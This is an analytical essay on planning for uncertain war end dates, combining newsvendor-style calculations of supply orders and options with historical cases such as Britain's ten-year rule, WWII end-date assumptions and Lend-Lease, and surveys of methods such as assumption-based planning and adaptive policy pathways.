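*Parallel Optimization* (2026), a textbook, lists some of the newsvendor model's simplifications. The model doesn't let the seller buy more papers at a higher price later in the day, and it assumes the seller cares only about expected profit, not about risk. Allowing later purchases requires a plan that changes with events, but the assumption about risk is a problem even for a single order.

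An expected cost is an average over many wars, but the ministry faces only one. With the 24-month order, the cost of error will be 18, 12, 0 or 72, depending on how long the war lasts. With the 48-month order it will be 42, 36, 24 or 0. A state that could survive a loss of 42 but not one of 72 has good reason to choose the larger order, despite its higher average cost.

The ministry doesn't need exact probabilities, because 24 months is the best order whenever the war has less than a 75% chance of ending by month 12 and at least a 75% chance of ending by month 24. Many different forecasts meet both conditions. But if the true chance of a 48-month war were 30% instead of 15%, the best order would be 48 months, and ordering 24 would have an expected cost 4.8 higher than necessary.

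A planner who trusts no probabilities can instead minimise the largest possible cost of error by ordering 37.5 months of supplies. At worst, this order wastes 31.5 months of supplies or leaves the army 10.5 months short, and either error costs 31.5. If the original probabilities were right, the expected cost would be 25.2 instead of 19.8. The method's weakness is that it depends entirely on the shortest and longest wars that somebody thought to list.

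**Shortages that cause deaths.** Course notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology give the example of blood stocks, where ordering too much leads to heavy waste and ordering too little may cause deaths. If a life has infinite value, the critical fraction is 1 and the planner must always order for the worst case. No hospital or army does that, partly because the money would also save lives elsewhere. In the notes, each hospital instead keeps a few days' supply and a city blood bank holds a larger shared reserve. This works because hospitals seldom all run short on the same day. In a long war every unit runs short together, so pooling helps much less.

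Planners can use the rule to work out what an order implies about the relative harm of shortage and surplus, though not to decide what a life is worth. A ministry that buys 24 months of supplies when it could have bought 48 is acting as if a missing month were less than about 5.7 times as bad as an unused one. Officials who find that ratio indefensible should buy more or explain what else they are spending the money on.

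**Harm that rises faster than the shortfall.** The critical fraction is calculated as if every missing month did the same harm, but an army can ration its shells for a while and then lose the front. Suppose the first 12 missing months do 3 units of harm each and every later one does 9. Each month of supplies between the twenty-fourth and the thirty-sixth then has an expected gain of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, against an expected loss of 0.85, so the ministry should order 36 months, although none of the four possible wars lasts exactly 36 months. The critical fraction no longer gives the answer, but comparing the expected gain and loss from one more month still does.

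The newsvendor rule already allows for shortages being worse than surpluses, so it works only if the forecast doesn't also allow for this. Suppose officials want to keep up morale or reassure lenders, and report probabilities of 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%. These figures imply an 80% chance that 12 months of supplies will be enough, so the ministry orders 12 months, at a true expected cost of 27.0. Now suppose a forecaster worried about shortages reports 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. The ministry orders 48 months, at a true expected cost of 29.4. With these numbers, the cautious forecast does more damage than the hopeful one, because both the forecast and the rule allow for the danger of a shortage.

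A planner who suspects a forecaster of shading the forecast could try to correct for it, but the forecaster may expect the correction and shade further. It is better to keep the two jobs separate, with the forecaster publishing honest probabilities and the ministry publishing the costs of error it used to size the commitment. This is awkward for a government, which may suffer politically for telling its soldiers and lenders that there is a 15% chance of four more years of war.

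### Why departments share one date

The example so far has one buyer placing one order, but a government at war has many departments, and what one buys is often useless without what another buys. Suppose shells and gun barrels each make up half the price of a month's supplies, and the guns need both. If the two buying offices each plan on 12 months, the expected cost of error is 27.0, as before. If the shell office plans on 12 months and the barrel office on the better figure of 24, the guns still stop firing after 12 months, and the second year's barrels are wasted. The expected cost rises to 33.0, so it is cheaper for both offices to use the worse figure than for only one to use the better figure.

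This is the best defence of a single planning assumption, and the Allied commanders made a version of it in the Second World War. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The Octagon Conference* reproduces a memorandum that the British Chiefs of Staff wrote on 13 September 1944, at the second Quebec conference. They wanted to agree with the American chiefs on a planning date for the end of the war against Japan, because redeploying forces, planning production and allocating manpower all had to be related to one. They recommended two years after the defeat of Germany, "to make due allowance for contingencies".

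That allowance was a margin for error like the one the newsvendor rule provides, but nobody had worked it out separately from the forecast, so a reader of the memorandum can't tell how long the British expected the war to last and how much they had added for safety. The Americans preferred 18 months, and the minutes don't record whether they expected a shorter war or wanted a smaller margin. The two sides agreed on 18 months for production and manpower, with periodic adjustment "to conform to the course of the war". They dropped redeployment from the list because the Americans hoped it wouldn't take two years.

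At the same meeting General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, said the army was using one year for planning demobilisation. He saw no conflict with the 18 months, and there needn't be one. Troops may go short if the war outlasts the production plan, whereas a demobilisation plan fails if peace comes before it is ready. The minutes don't record Marshall's reasoning, but these risks would justify assuming a later date for production and an earlier one for demobilisation.

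A limited budget is another reason for departments to plan for the same date. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a newsstand wants to stock 241 copies of three journals but has room for only 200. The journals have the same costs, so the best solution is to cut the orders until each journal has the same chance, about 72%, of meeting demand. Supplies that must last until a war ends have the same chance of lasting only if they cover the same number of months. Departments that share a budget and have similar costs of error should therefore plan for the same date, even if their supplies are unrelated. According to the notes, the problem becomes much harder when the costs differ, as they often do between ammunition and office furniture.

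When departments all plan for the same date, it also means that if one is wrong about the date, they all are. If the war lasts longer than planned, no department will have a surplus to lend. This matters most for supplies that can replace each other, such as two kinds of fuel, because some disagreement between departments about the date would have left one of them with a reserve.

Planners who agree on a date must also agree on which event it marks. In July 1945 the United States Chiefs of Staff's *Planning Date for the End of Organized Resistance by Japan* proposed 15 November 1946, about 18 months after Germany's surrender. The chiefs avoided the phrase "end of the war" because certain American laws would lapse at fixed times after the war ended, and the government would still need them while it occupied Japan.

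## War plans that fixed an end date

It was common to plan for a war to end by a fixed date, as the Allied chiefs did when they settled on 18 months for the war against Japan. British official historians later recorded many such dates, along with who set them and what departments built or hired because of them. Better forecasting would help only when a plan of this kind fails because the date was wrong. A plan can also fail when the date was about right but planners kept nothing in reserve, or when they noticed the error too late to correct it.

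### Ten years without a great war

The best-known British case is an assumption about how long peace would last. On 15 August 1919, nine months after the armistice, the War Cabinet decided that Britain need not expect a great war for ten years. It told the army, navy and air force to draw up their budgets on that assumption, while leaving room to expand trained units in an emergency, as the prime minister explained to Parliament (Hansard, 1924). In another answer recorded in Hansard, Sir Laming Worthington-Evans, as war secretary, confirmed that his department had received the instruction.

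The motive was to save money. Three days after the decision, a speaker in the Commons recalled the Duke of Wellington's advice after the defeat of Napoleon (Hansard, 1919). In the speaker's version, Wellington saw no peril "except the financial peril, the social peril, the industrial peril", and Britain then fought no big European war for forty years. This bases a forecast on a single past case.

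Even so, the forecast was correct, since Britain entered no great war until September 1939, twenty years later. The trouble came when the government renewed the assumption. The British Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928) records that in July 1928 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet, recommended assuming "that at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". From then on the ten years started again every day, so anyone who held the assumption on every date would have to believe that a major war would never come.

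The 1928 recommendations called for the committee to review the assumption each year before the services drew up their budgets, and its secretary had to remind the prime minister to put the review on the agenda. Any department that thought circumstances had made the assumption doubtful had a duty to ask for an earlier review. But nobody named an observable sign that would end the assumption, so an official who expected war had to persuade the committee. The cabinet dropped the rule in 1932, after Japanese attacks on Manchuria and Shanghai prompted a last protest from the Chiefs of Staff.

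Taken literally, the assumption was true every day from August 1919 until September 1929 and false after that, so it was right for about ten of its roughly thirteen years. Britain still had seven years to prepare when the cabinet dropped it. According to *Between the Wars*, a chapter of Hancock and Gowing's official history *British War Economy*, the government then took a considerable time to accept German, Japanese and possibly Italian aggression as the basis for its plans, and urgent preparation replaced leisurely study in about 1935. Britain therefore lost about as much time to the slow start after the rule ended as to the years when the rule was false.

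The rule also hampered planning that would have cost very little. In 1928 the officials responsible for munitions supply asked what kind of war they should prepare for, including whether the country would be mountainous or level and the climate hot or cold. The Committee of Imperial Defence could tell them only that some wars were little and others great. Without a more specific answer, they couldn't estimate how much steel, labour or factory space a war would need. The government was right in 1928 that no major war would come in the next ten years, but it had no hedge against being wrong, which a few detailed studies of possible wars would have provided.

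Historians have disagreed about how much damage the rule did. Since the 1980s they have tended to think it had little effect on the services before 1924 and mattered mainly between 1925 and 1932, when the Treasury used it to hold down defence spending. The Treasury would have wanted lower spending anyway, so some of the cuts would probably have come without the rule.

### Staking the workforce on 1944

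By late 1943 Britain had no more workers to mobilise. *Manpower*, another chapter of the same history, reports that the services and industry asked for 1.19 million more people for 1944, when the working population was going to fall by about 150,000 even before battle casualties.

Churchill put two assumptions to his ministers. The first was that Germany would be beaten by the end of 1944, in which case Britain could stop making weapons that would not be ready by then, stop training men who could not fight by then, and concentrate all its resources on one year. The second was that the war would last well beyond 1944, in which case the forces and munitions industries were already too large to sustain, and the government would have to shrink both together.

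Ministers chose to plan on victory by the end of 1944. In December 1943, the War Cabinet allotted the services 289,000 more people for 1944 and cut 302,000 from the three departments that supplied the services. The Ministry of Supply, which equipped the army, was to lose 220,000 of these.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, four months after the assumed date, but the plan was in difficulty well before the end of 1944. Soon after the Normandy landings, the army needed more men to limit the number of divisions it had to break up. In September ministers raised its intake for the year from 147,000 to 217,000, and it took in 244,000. The Ministry of Supply lost only 138,000 workers because it needed the rest for artificial harbours and shells, while the Ministry of Aircraft Production lost 297,000 instead of the planned 69,000. A group of essential civilian industries, including coal and inland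 transport, gained 30,000 instead of 123,000.

The assumed end date explains little of this. The historians attribute the new demands to the harbours, heavy use of artillery in Italy and invasion traffic on the railways, all of which would have arisen whatever date ministers had assumed. Requirements could also be badly wrong for reasons unrelated to the end date. In December 1942 the War Cabinet allotted the aircraft ministry 503,000 more workers over eighteen months. By July 1943 it had cut the figure to 259,000, having concluded that the ministry's original demand was greatly exaggerated.

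The end of 1944 was partly a forecast and partly up to the planners, because a maximum effort in 1944 made victory that year more likely, and a smaller army might have prolonged the war. Ministers also had a hedge that the manpower tables didn't show, since American forces could make up for the decline in British ones if the war went on. The historians judged that American mobilisation was by then great enough "to make the gamble safe". A country fighting alone would have had much less reason to take that gamble.

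### Six end dates in sixteen months

The British government kept changing its assumptions about when the war with Germany would end. *Stage Two*, also from *British War Economy*, lists them.

| Date of assumption | Assumed end of the war | Compared with the surrender on 8 May 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1943 | End of 1944 | Four months too early |
| 15 June 1944 | Not beyond 30 June 1945 | Correct, with seven and a half weeks to spare |
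| 4 September 1944 | By 31 December 1944 | Four months too early |
| 25 October 1944 | By 30 June 1945 | Correct, with seven and a half weeks to spare |
| 25 January 1945 | Between 1 July and 1 November 1945 | Range began nearly eight weeks too late |
| 29 March 1945 | By 31 May 1945 | Correct, with three weeks to spare |

The end date ministers were using in June 1944 proved correct. They had reason to revise it later, because the news from the front changed. But in September they moved the date six months earlier, and within eight weeks they moved it back. A department that had acted on the September date at once would have dismissed workers it soon wanted back.

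Most of the munitions departments did not get that far. *The Demobilisation of Industry*, a chapter of the companion official history of war production, explains that the War Cabinet used the December 1944 date for its manpower calculations. But in October it refused to cut munitions output any further than an end date of 30 June 1945 would justify. By then ministers were less sure of an early victory. The United States had also just promised Britain large supplies for the war against Japan, and cutting British production while asking for them would have been awkward.

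The aircraft ministry also postponed some of its cuts. It said it worried more that Americans would think Britain was returning to civilian trade too soon than that Britain would run short of aircraft. So Britain's protection against a longer war came partly from a concern about American opinion that was unrelated to how long the war would last. Another government in the same position might well have made the cuts.

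The heavy fighting of late 1944 required more field ammunition than the Ministry of Supply was making, and the ministry had to restore maximum production of empty shells. At the end of November it received high priority for materials and labour, but it doubted that it had time to build up enough capacity to meet the new targets. The government had corrected its planned end date for the war only a month earlier, on 25 October. This is the clearest British case of a correction that came too late. The early date was not the only cause of the shortage, however, because output of filled shells had peaked in the last quarter of 1942, a year before ministers chose to plan on victory in 1944.

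Relying on an ally for equipment is weak protection against a longer war if the ally needs the same equipment at the same time. Britain relied on American tanks as well as its own. When the US War Department decided to keep all American tank output for US forces, British factories had to return to full production, although some of the main firms were already converting to heavy vehicles and tractors. The Americans resumed deliveries after a short interval.

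In January 1945 the Chiefs of Staff estimated that 30 June was the earliest the war could be expected to end and that it was unlikely to continue beyond 1 November. Churchill asked the production ministers to fit their plans to both dates, which for ammunition meant planning for 1 November. The critical fraction would also support using the later date for anything whose shortage is far worse than a surplus.

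Because of this caution, the ministry could not substantially cut shell and tank output until after Churchill's minute of 29 March, less than six weeks before the surrender. One group of tanks was due to reach its maximum rate of production in September 1945 and another its full rate in November, months after the end of the war they were mainly meant for.

### The American shell shortage

American forces had a worse ammunition problem. *Supplying the Armies*, a chapter of Roland Ruppenthal's official history of US Army logistics in Europe, calls the shortage of field artillery ammunition the most persistent and serious supply problem of the eleven-month campaign. During the fighting, TIME's *An Army Without Shells?* reported an infantry officer's complaint that his men were "getting cut up for want of a few more American shells". Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army Service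 Forces, warned a Senate committee of a potentially dangerous shortage in military production.

According to Ruppenthal, the army first restricted firing shortly after the Normandy landings because it had trouble unloading ammunition on the beaches. The restrictions continued, with little relaxation, because resupply from the United States was uncertain. Officials may have caused that uncertainty by setting too early an end date and cutting production too soon, but a lack of shipping, or guns that fired more than planners had allowed for, could also have caused it. The shortage is therefore weak evidence against fixed end dates, unless production records show that officials cut production because of such a date.

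Measuring stocks in days of supply could also mislead planners. The army in Europe held more than its authorised 75 days of supply for well over half of all types of artillery ammunition, but the problems were in the main types, which accounted for most of the firing. A day of supply was also based on the War Department's planned rate of fire, so a 75-day stock would last 37.5 days if guns fired at twice that rate. A planner with the right end date can still run out of ammunition if the assumed rate of use is too low.

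### Eighteen months of Stage II

British and American planners called the war up to Germany's defeat Stage I, and the period from then to Japan's defeat Stage II. Under the Lend-Lease programme, the United States had been supplying Britain with weapons, food and other goods without asking for cash. In the autumn of 1944 the two governments agreed to continue it during Stage II. The aid was therefore conditional on Germany having been defeated and Japan still fighting, and nobody had to predict the date of either defeat for the principle to apply.

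To work out the quantities, however, they had to assume how long Stage II, the war with Japan after Germany's defeat, would last. British planners had long assumed three years. They reduced this to two years in April 1944 and then to the eighteen months agreed at Quebec. The request for munitions that John Maynard Keynes and his colleagues presented in Washington that October was based on Stage II running from 1 January 1945 to the middle of 1946.

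For the first year, the British asked for munitions worth about 54% of the 1944 total and other supplies worth about 71%. The Americans accepted most of these requests, including 98% of the munitions in the amended request. But the two sides signed no final document, and nearly a fifth of the agreed munitions had no firm commitment of supply.

Stage II lasted a little over three months, from May 1945 to 14 August. Assuming a longer Stage II had been a sensible precaution when planning for weapons, but Britain was also counting on the extra months to prepare its economy for peace.

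Britain planned for 4.5 million people to leave the forces and munitions work by the end of the first year of Stage II. After casualties, retirements and other losses, civilian work would gain about 2.6 million people, 800,000 fewer than it needed. Exports had fallen below a third of their pre-war volume, and the government hoped to double them within that year, to about 60% of the pre-war level. Until then, American aid would cover much of the food and oil that Britain could not yet pay for.

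The war ended before most of this could happen. When Japan surrendered, the supply departments estimated that they still had nearly three million people working on munitions. They hoped to release 40% of them within eight weeks, though officials admitted that the estimates were little more than intelligent guesses.

The United States then ended Lend-Lease. *Blow to Britain*, a newspaper report of the prime minister's statement, puts Britain's overseas outgoings just before Japan's defeat at £2 billion a year. Exports were bringing in £350 million a year and other sources, mainly temporary, were bringing in £450 million, leaving a gap of £1.2 billion. In late 1944 the government had expected a total deficit of at least £1 billion over the first three years of peace. The two deficits are not directly comparable, because the August 1945 outgoings were those of a country still at war and would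 presumably fall as the forces came home.

The British had not expected Lend-Lease aid to continue for long after Japan's defeat, but they had hoped for a less sudden end, according to *Sudden End of Lend-Lease*. Leo Crowley, the American official in charge of foreign economic aid, replied that it was the war with Japan that had ended suddenly, as the N.Z. Press Association's *More British Food Cuts Likely* reported. He had a point, since the aid was to end when the war did, with no notice period.

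The Spectator (1945) attributed the shock to Lend-Lease aid stopping completely, without consultation and before Britain had time to readjust, while British forces in the Far East were still busy with operations that followed from the war. It also thought the previous British government should have foreseen this and opened talks. A minimum period of aid, or a gradual reduction after Japan's defeat, would have solved the problem. Congress might have refused either, because American officials had long doubted that they could defend Lend-Lease there if it seemed to help Britain build up its reserves or export industries.

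Even if Stage II had lasted as long as estimated, some of the promised supplies might not have arrived. The agreement was already weakening before Germany surrendered, and President Truman issued a directive on military supplies that contradicted what the two sides had agreed in Washington. The British Chiefs of Staff's *Lend-Lease to the United Kingdom* (2 July 1945) restated the understandings for the American agencies handling the aid, though it noted that the US administration had recently affirmed them.

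Because the aid was tied to Germany's defeat and not to a date, nobody had to renegotiate when Germany surrendered four months after the date in the British request. But the plans for workers and exports still depended on the war with Japan lasting at least a year. As with Marshall's one-year date for demobilisation, Britain had good reason to prepare its finances for a shorter war than its munitions plan assumed.

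### Counting the dates that worked

These cases may make fixed dates look worse than they are, because failed plans lead to inquiries and complaints and give historians more to write about than successful ones. The list of six end dates is useful here because it includes the successes. Three of the six were limits that the war stayed within, and the last was accurate enough for departments to start reducing production. But one government made all six assumptions about the same war, so they aren't six independent tests and can't show how often fixed dates fail in general.

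Some plans succeeded even though their date was wrong. *Towards Peace*, a chapter of *British War Economy*, notes that plans for demobilisation and the return to civilian production assumed that the war with Japan would last many months longer than the war with Germany. Hancock and Gowing still thought that, with one or two important exceptions, those plans would probably be judged to have worked in practice.

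The demobilisation scheme set the order in which soldiers would go home, mainly by age and length of service. The same order would work whether releases began in 1945 or 1947. The 1918 scheme had released men by industry, and it failed because soldiers did not accept it as fair. In 1944 the government also guaranteed farm prices until the end of the 1947 harvest, which was late enough to cover several possible end dates for the war. Its housing target was to have 300,000 permanent homes built or under construction by the end of the second year after the war in Europe, so the deadline depended on when that war ended.

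The record probably also understates the waste from planning for too long a war. Soldiers complain to reporters when they run out of shells, but nobody in the field suffers from a surplus in a warehouse. It is also hard to notice the exports that a factory didn't make because it was still producing tanks.

Sometimes delay prevented the waste. In 1945 Churchill wanted British troops in the Far East to have comforts as close as possible to those of American troops, and the army ordered large numbers of refrigerators, air-conditioning units and electric fans. The orders came so late that industry could not have filled a substantial part of them that year. Japan surrendered before the government had to consider emergency measures to fill them faster.

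None of these governments worked out a plan for each possible end date, so the cases can't show how well such plans would have done. Churchill's two assumptions in 1943 came closest, but ministers chose one, and the committee they appointed calculated manpower figures only for that one.

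## Writing requirements that depend on what happens

A conditional plan would have given Churchill's ministers manpower figures for both of his 1943 assumptions about when the war would end. It would also have specified which supplies to order at once, which to keep available in case the war ran on, and who would decide that it had.

### Drafting the plan

It helps to start with the decisions and leave the scenarios until later. The planner lists everything the organisation may have to buy, build, hire or borrow, with the lead time for each, then counts back from the date of need to find the last day to decide. This usually makes the problem smaller, because anything available within a few weeks can wait, and some decisions are the same for every end date. For example, Britain's order for sending soldiers home needed no second version for a longer war, although the plan for a weapon that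 takes eighteen months to deliver probably does need one.

The next step is to find the assumptions that would undermine the plan if they failed. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a guide for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) call an assumption important if its failure would significantly change the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. One assumption they found in Army doctrine was that American soldiers would fight alongside those of other nations. The Army had spent heavily on preparing for this, but the assumption was not important in this sense, because operations would stay the same if the Army fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work was important, because the doctrine depended on them.

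Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar and colleagues suggest taking each choice in the plan and asking what would have to be true for it to be right. A war ministry that does this will quickly find the end date it has assumed. It may also find that it has assumed a rate of fire or continued tank deliveries from an ally.

The planner can then choose scenarios, which should differ in what they require. A supply officer can treat a treaty in month 24 and a ceasefire in month 24 as one scenario if the army goes home either way. A 12-month war at twice the expected rate of fire needs its own scenario because it takes twice as many shells. Ten assumptions that may each hold or fail give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to write out, so a reasonable place to start is with the failed assumptions that would change the earliest and largest orders.

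Each scenario then needs a requirement with a quantity and a date. Ukraine's Ministry of Finance gave no figure for a longer war in its summary of the 2026 declaration. The requirements are easier to use if each one lists only what it adds to the requirement for the next shorter scenario. In the invented war, every scenario needs supplies for the first 6 months, and only the longest needs them for months 25 to 48.

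The planner divides the total into what to buy now, what to reserve with an option and what to leave uncovered. The plan should list the uncovered part as an accepted gap, so that the minister who signs it knows about the shortage. Every reserved item needs a trigger, a named person who acts on it and money for the action.

### What an option saves

Suppose the war ministry's supplier offers an option to reserve capacity for 0.2 per month of supplies, paid today. If the ministry uses that capacity, it pays the usual price of 1 plus a surcharge of 0.5. As before, an unused month of firm supplies wastes 1, a missing month does net harm of 3, and the calculation leaves out the ordinary cost of supplying the war.

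If *p* is the chance that the war will still be running in a given month, the expected cost is 1 − *p* if the ministry buys that month's supplies now, 0.2 + 0.5*p* if it reserves them, and 3*p* if it leaves a gap. The ministry can choose the cheapest option for each month.

| Months of the war | Chance of need | Buy now | Reserve | Leave a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 100% | 0 | 0.70 | 3.00 |
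| 7–12 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 2.10 |
| 13–24 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 25–48 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.275 | 0.45 |

It should therefore buy 12 months and reserve months 13 to 48. The expected cost is 6 × 0.30 + 12 × 0.40 + 24 × 0.275 = 13.2, a third less than the 19.8 of the best firm order. The reduction is larger in the worst outcome, a four-year war, where the error cost falls from 72 with the 24-month firm order to 25.2 with the option.

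So far we have assumed that reserved supplies arrive as soon as the ministry asks for them. If delivery takes time, there are some months for which the ministry can no longer rely on reserved supplies, even though reserving was worthwhile before. It has to buy supplies for those months now or leave them uncovered.

| Delivery delay | Buy now | Reserve | Accept a gap | Expected cost | Saving on best firm order |
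|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–12 | 13–48 | None | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| 6 months | 1–18 | 19–24 and 31–48 | 25–30 | 15.45 | 4.35 |
| 12 months | 1–24 | 37–48 | 25–36 | 17.7 | 2.1 |
| 24 months | 1–24 | None | 25–48 | 19.8 | 0 |

The war can end only at months 6, 12, 24 and 48, so the ministry learns at the end of month 12 whether it will last into a second year. With the six-month delay, supplies called up then arrive in time for month 19. The ministry could call up supplies for months 13 to 18 earlier, but it would pay the surcharge before knowing whether it needed them, and buying them at the start is cheaper.

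The same thing happens after month 24, when supplies called up immediately don't arrive until month 31. Calling up supplies for months 25 to 30 in advance would waste them in 62.5% of the wars that last past month 12. The expected cost of doing so is 0.65 a month, compared with 0.45 for going without the supplies.

Time spent finding out what has happened has the same effect as delivery time. If officials need three months to be sure that the fighting will continue, and delivery takes another three, the six-month row applies. Conditional plans are therefore worth most when lead times are short and everyone can quickly see whether the event has happened. With a 24-month delay, the option is worthless and the ministry is left with the firm order.

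The accepted gap is the least realistic part of the plan. The calculation treats every missing month as equally bad, but an army that goes six months without supplies may no longer exist when the next delivery arrives. If a missing month is more than about 4.3 times as bad as an unused one, the ministry should call up months 25 to 30 before it knows whether it will need them.

The supplier may also fail to deliver, as Britain briefly found with American tanks. If the ministry loses its fee whenever this happens, the supplier must be at least 80% reliable for reserving stocks for months 13 to 24, with no delivery delay, to be better than buying them. For months 25 to 48, where the alternative is a gap in supply, 53% is enough. Reserving stocks from an unreliable ally is therefore a poor substitute for buying those the army will probably need, but it may still be worthwhile for an unlikely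 fourth year.

### Rules for triggers

Some actions shouldn't wait for a trigger. To find them, Dewar and colleagues have planners ask whether there will be any warning that an assumption is failing, and whether it will come early enough for the action to work. If no warning is likely, they then ask whether the organisation could act fast enough after the assumption fails. Planners should consider including an action in the present plan if it can't be completed in time in either case.

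A trigger also has to be clear enough that people agree when it has been met. In one future that the Army planners studied, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. The obvious signpost was the UN intervening in conflicts that the United States would once have handled. But Dewar and colleagues thought that even UN intervention in all of the next seven conflicts would be ambiguous. One solution is to set a threshold in advance, such as three interventions in two years, which is arbitrary but easy to check.

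They also prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent. A government at war can easily announce that it wants peace, whereas sending soldiers home is expensive and visible. Researchers working on the Dutch flood programme add that a signpost should be measurable, timely, reliable, convincing and connected to the institutions that must respond to it.

Earlier signs tend to be less reliable. With a 12-month delivery delay, the ministry would have to decide at month 12, on the basis of an early sign, whether to order deliveries for months 25 to 36. Suppose it reserves those deliveries and confirms them only if the sign points to a long war. If the sign is right 90% of the time, for both long and short wars, this reduces the total expected cost from 17.7 to 16.5. If the sign is right 80% of the time, the cost falls only to 17.4. The open negotiations in the earlier example are too weak a sign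 to justify the reservation fee.

The people watching for the signpost often work outside the organisation that wrote the plan. For instance, an army's doctrine writers depend on intelligence agencies to track foreign weapons, so the plan should name both the agency and the official who acts on its report.

The requirement should also set out what happens if the people applying it can't agree. Britain's ten-year rule put the burden of ending it on the officials who were worried about war. Where a shortage would do more harm than a surplus, it is safer to let the order go ahead after, say, thirty days unless a named person stops it.

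### Four established methods

Unlike the option calculation, the four existing methods below don't require planners to assign a probability to each end date before starting.

**Assumption-Based Planning** starts from an existing plan. Planners identify its important and vulnerable assumptions and define signposts that would show an assumption weakening. They then look for *shaping actions*, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. If Kyiv's plan assumes that foreign money will arrive, lobbying lenders is a shaping action, and listing payments to postpone if the money doesn't come is a hedging action.

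Dewar and colleagues used the method on Army 21, the US Army's planning for up to thirty years ahead. They read the documents behind a new operating concept, interviewed its developers and arrived at 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. To find out what might make these assumptions fail, they asked 16 RAND analysts and Army officers to imagine they had been asleep for thirty years. The participants could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and then had to work out what the Army now did. Their questions showed which changes they thought mattered.

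The team picked four assumptions to treat as false, and participants in a three-day workshop developed a future around each. For the future in which American dominance had faded, they redesigned the Army around a combat force of only three to five divisions, with reserves for work at home and a third part to train them.

Planners using the method only have to judge that an assumption could plausibly fail. They use rough probabilities if the list of assumptions grows too long and they need to drop the least risky ones. Dewar and colleagues admit that nobody can quickly prove that a planning method works, or prove it from one plan without a rival to compare it with. They instead rely on whether planners find the method useful, which is a weak test because planners may enjoy a workshop that has no effect.

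A business case in Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book with the same title, shows what a hedge adds. A manufacturer's plans seemed to assume that the economy would keep booming. Late in 2000 its head of planning agreed that the firm should think about a downturn, but the market fell before the firm had done so. The firm was less surprised than it might have been, but it wasn't fully prepared.

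Dewar and colleagues retell Peter Schwartz's account of how planners at Shell, the oil company, considered a future in which Soviet reform let cheap gas into Europe. Because that future was plausible, Shell worked to cut the cost of a planned gas platform and avoided overpaying for oil fields. When oil prices later collapsed, it could buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier. These hedges made sense even without a date for Soviet reform. However, companies are more likely to tell stories about scenarios that came true.

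**Robust Decision Making** tests a plan against far more futures than a workshop could discuss. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes the method. Analysts use a computer to simulate each candidate strategy in a large set of plausible futures. They find the futures in which a promising strategy does badly, work out what those futures have in common and look for a cheap way to hedge against them. Finally, they calculate how likely the remaining bad futures would have to be to justify choosing a different strategy.

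The war ministry's problem is small enough to do this by hand. The 24-month order loses the most in a four-year war. Reserving months 25 to 48, with no delivery delay, costs 4.8 and reduces the largest possible loss from 72 to 22.8. The ministry has used no probabilities so far. In a four-year war the reserve saves 60 before the fee. Since 4.8 is 8% of 60, the reserve is worth buying for anyone who thinks such a war has more than an 8% chance.

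Lempert and Michael Schlesinger applied the method to cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. They found that the choice of near-term strategy depended mainly on the likelihood of large climate damage and of a highly variable climate, and little on the other uncertainties they considered. They could then map the beliefs under which one strategy, a rate of cuts plus the indicators for changing it, remained the best choice. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes another application, to a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

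Success in a model is weaker evidence than success in practice, and a model's results depend on what the analysts put into it. Lempert and colleagues say that a critic should always ask which plausible models, values and strategies the analysts left out.

**Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways**, developed by the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, is a method for planning sequences of actions. Planners describe the present situation, their objectives and the main uncertainties, and list the actions they could take. They estimate when each action would stop being good enough (its "sell-by date") under several scenarios. Then they join the actions into possible routes, choose a preferred one, and set signposts and triggers for moving to the next action.

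The developers illustrated the method with long-term water management in the Rhine delta. The Delta Programme, the Dutch national programme for flood protection and water supply, has used pathways to identify which decisions to make soon and which options to keep for later.

In an invented example, a dike is safe until the sea has risen 50 cm and takes 20 years to replace. If the sea rises 1 cm a year, the dike stays safe for 50 years, and work on its replacement must start when the rise reaches 30 cm. At 2 cm a year, it stays safe for 25 years, and work must start at 10 cm. Planners who waited for 30 cm at that rate would start ten years too late. They can choose 10 cm as the trigger without giving either rate a probability, but they have still judged that 2 cm a year is worth preparing for and that 5 cm a year is not.

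Whether a conditional plan can work depends on how its lead time compares with the warning available. A 20-year lead time can work for a dike, because a rising sea gives decades of warning, but it would ruin a plan for a war. Planners therefore can't carry a rule about acceptable lead times from one field to another.

**Capability-based planning**, common in defence and homeland security, focuses on what an organisation must be able to do instead of on one expected enemy or disaster. Planners list the tasks involved in each of a range of scenarios, usually as a verb and an object, such as "evacuate casualties". They identify the abilities that are needed in many scenarios or essential in the worst ones, compare these with the organisation's existing abilities and decide which gaps to fill. They can leave the scenarios unweighted or add probabilities later.

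*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which piloted the method for AI emergencies, gives two government examples. Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) derived its Target Capabilities List from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of the 15 involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards what terrorist attacks would require. If planners count how many scenarios need an ability, one that is useful only against terrorists could score 12 out of 15, or 80%. The list is then weighted as if 80% of emergencies would be terrorist attacks, even if nobody at FEMA believed that.

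### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Climate scientists had already argued in public about scenarios without probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* called accurate prediction of emissions "virtually impossible". The IPCC gave none of the scenarios a probability and recommended using a range of them in any analysis.

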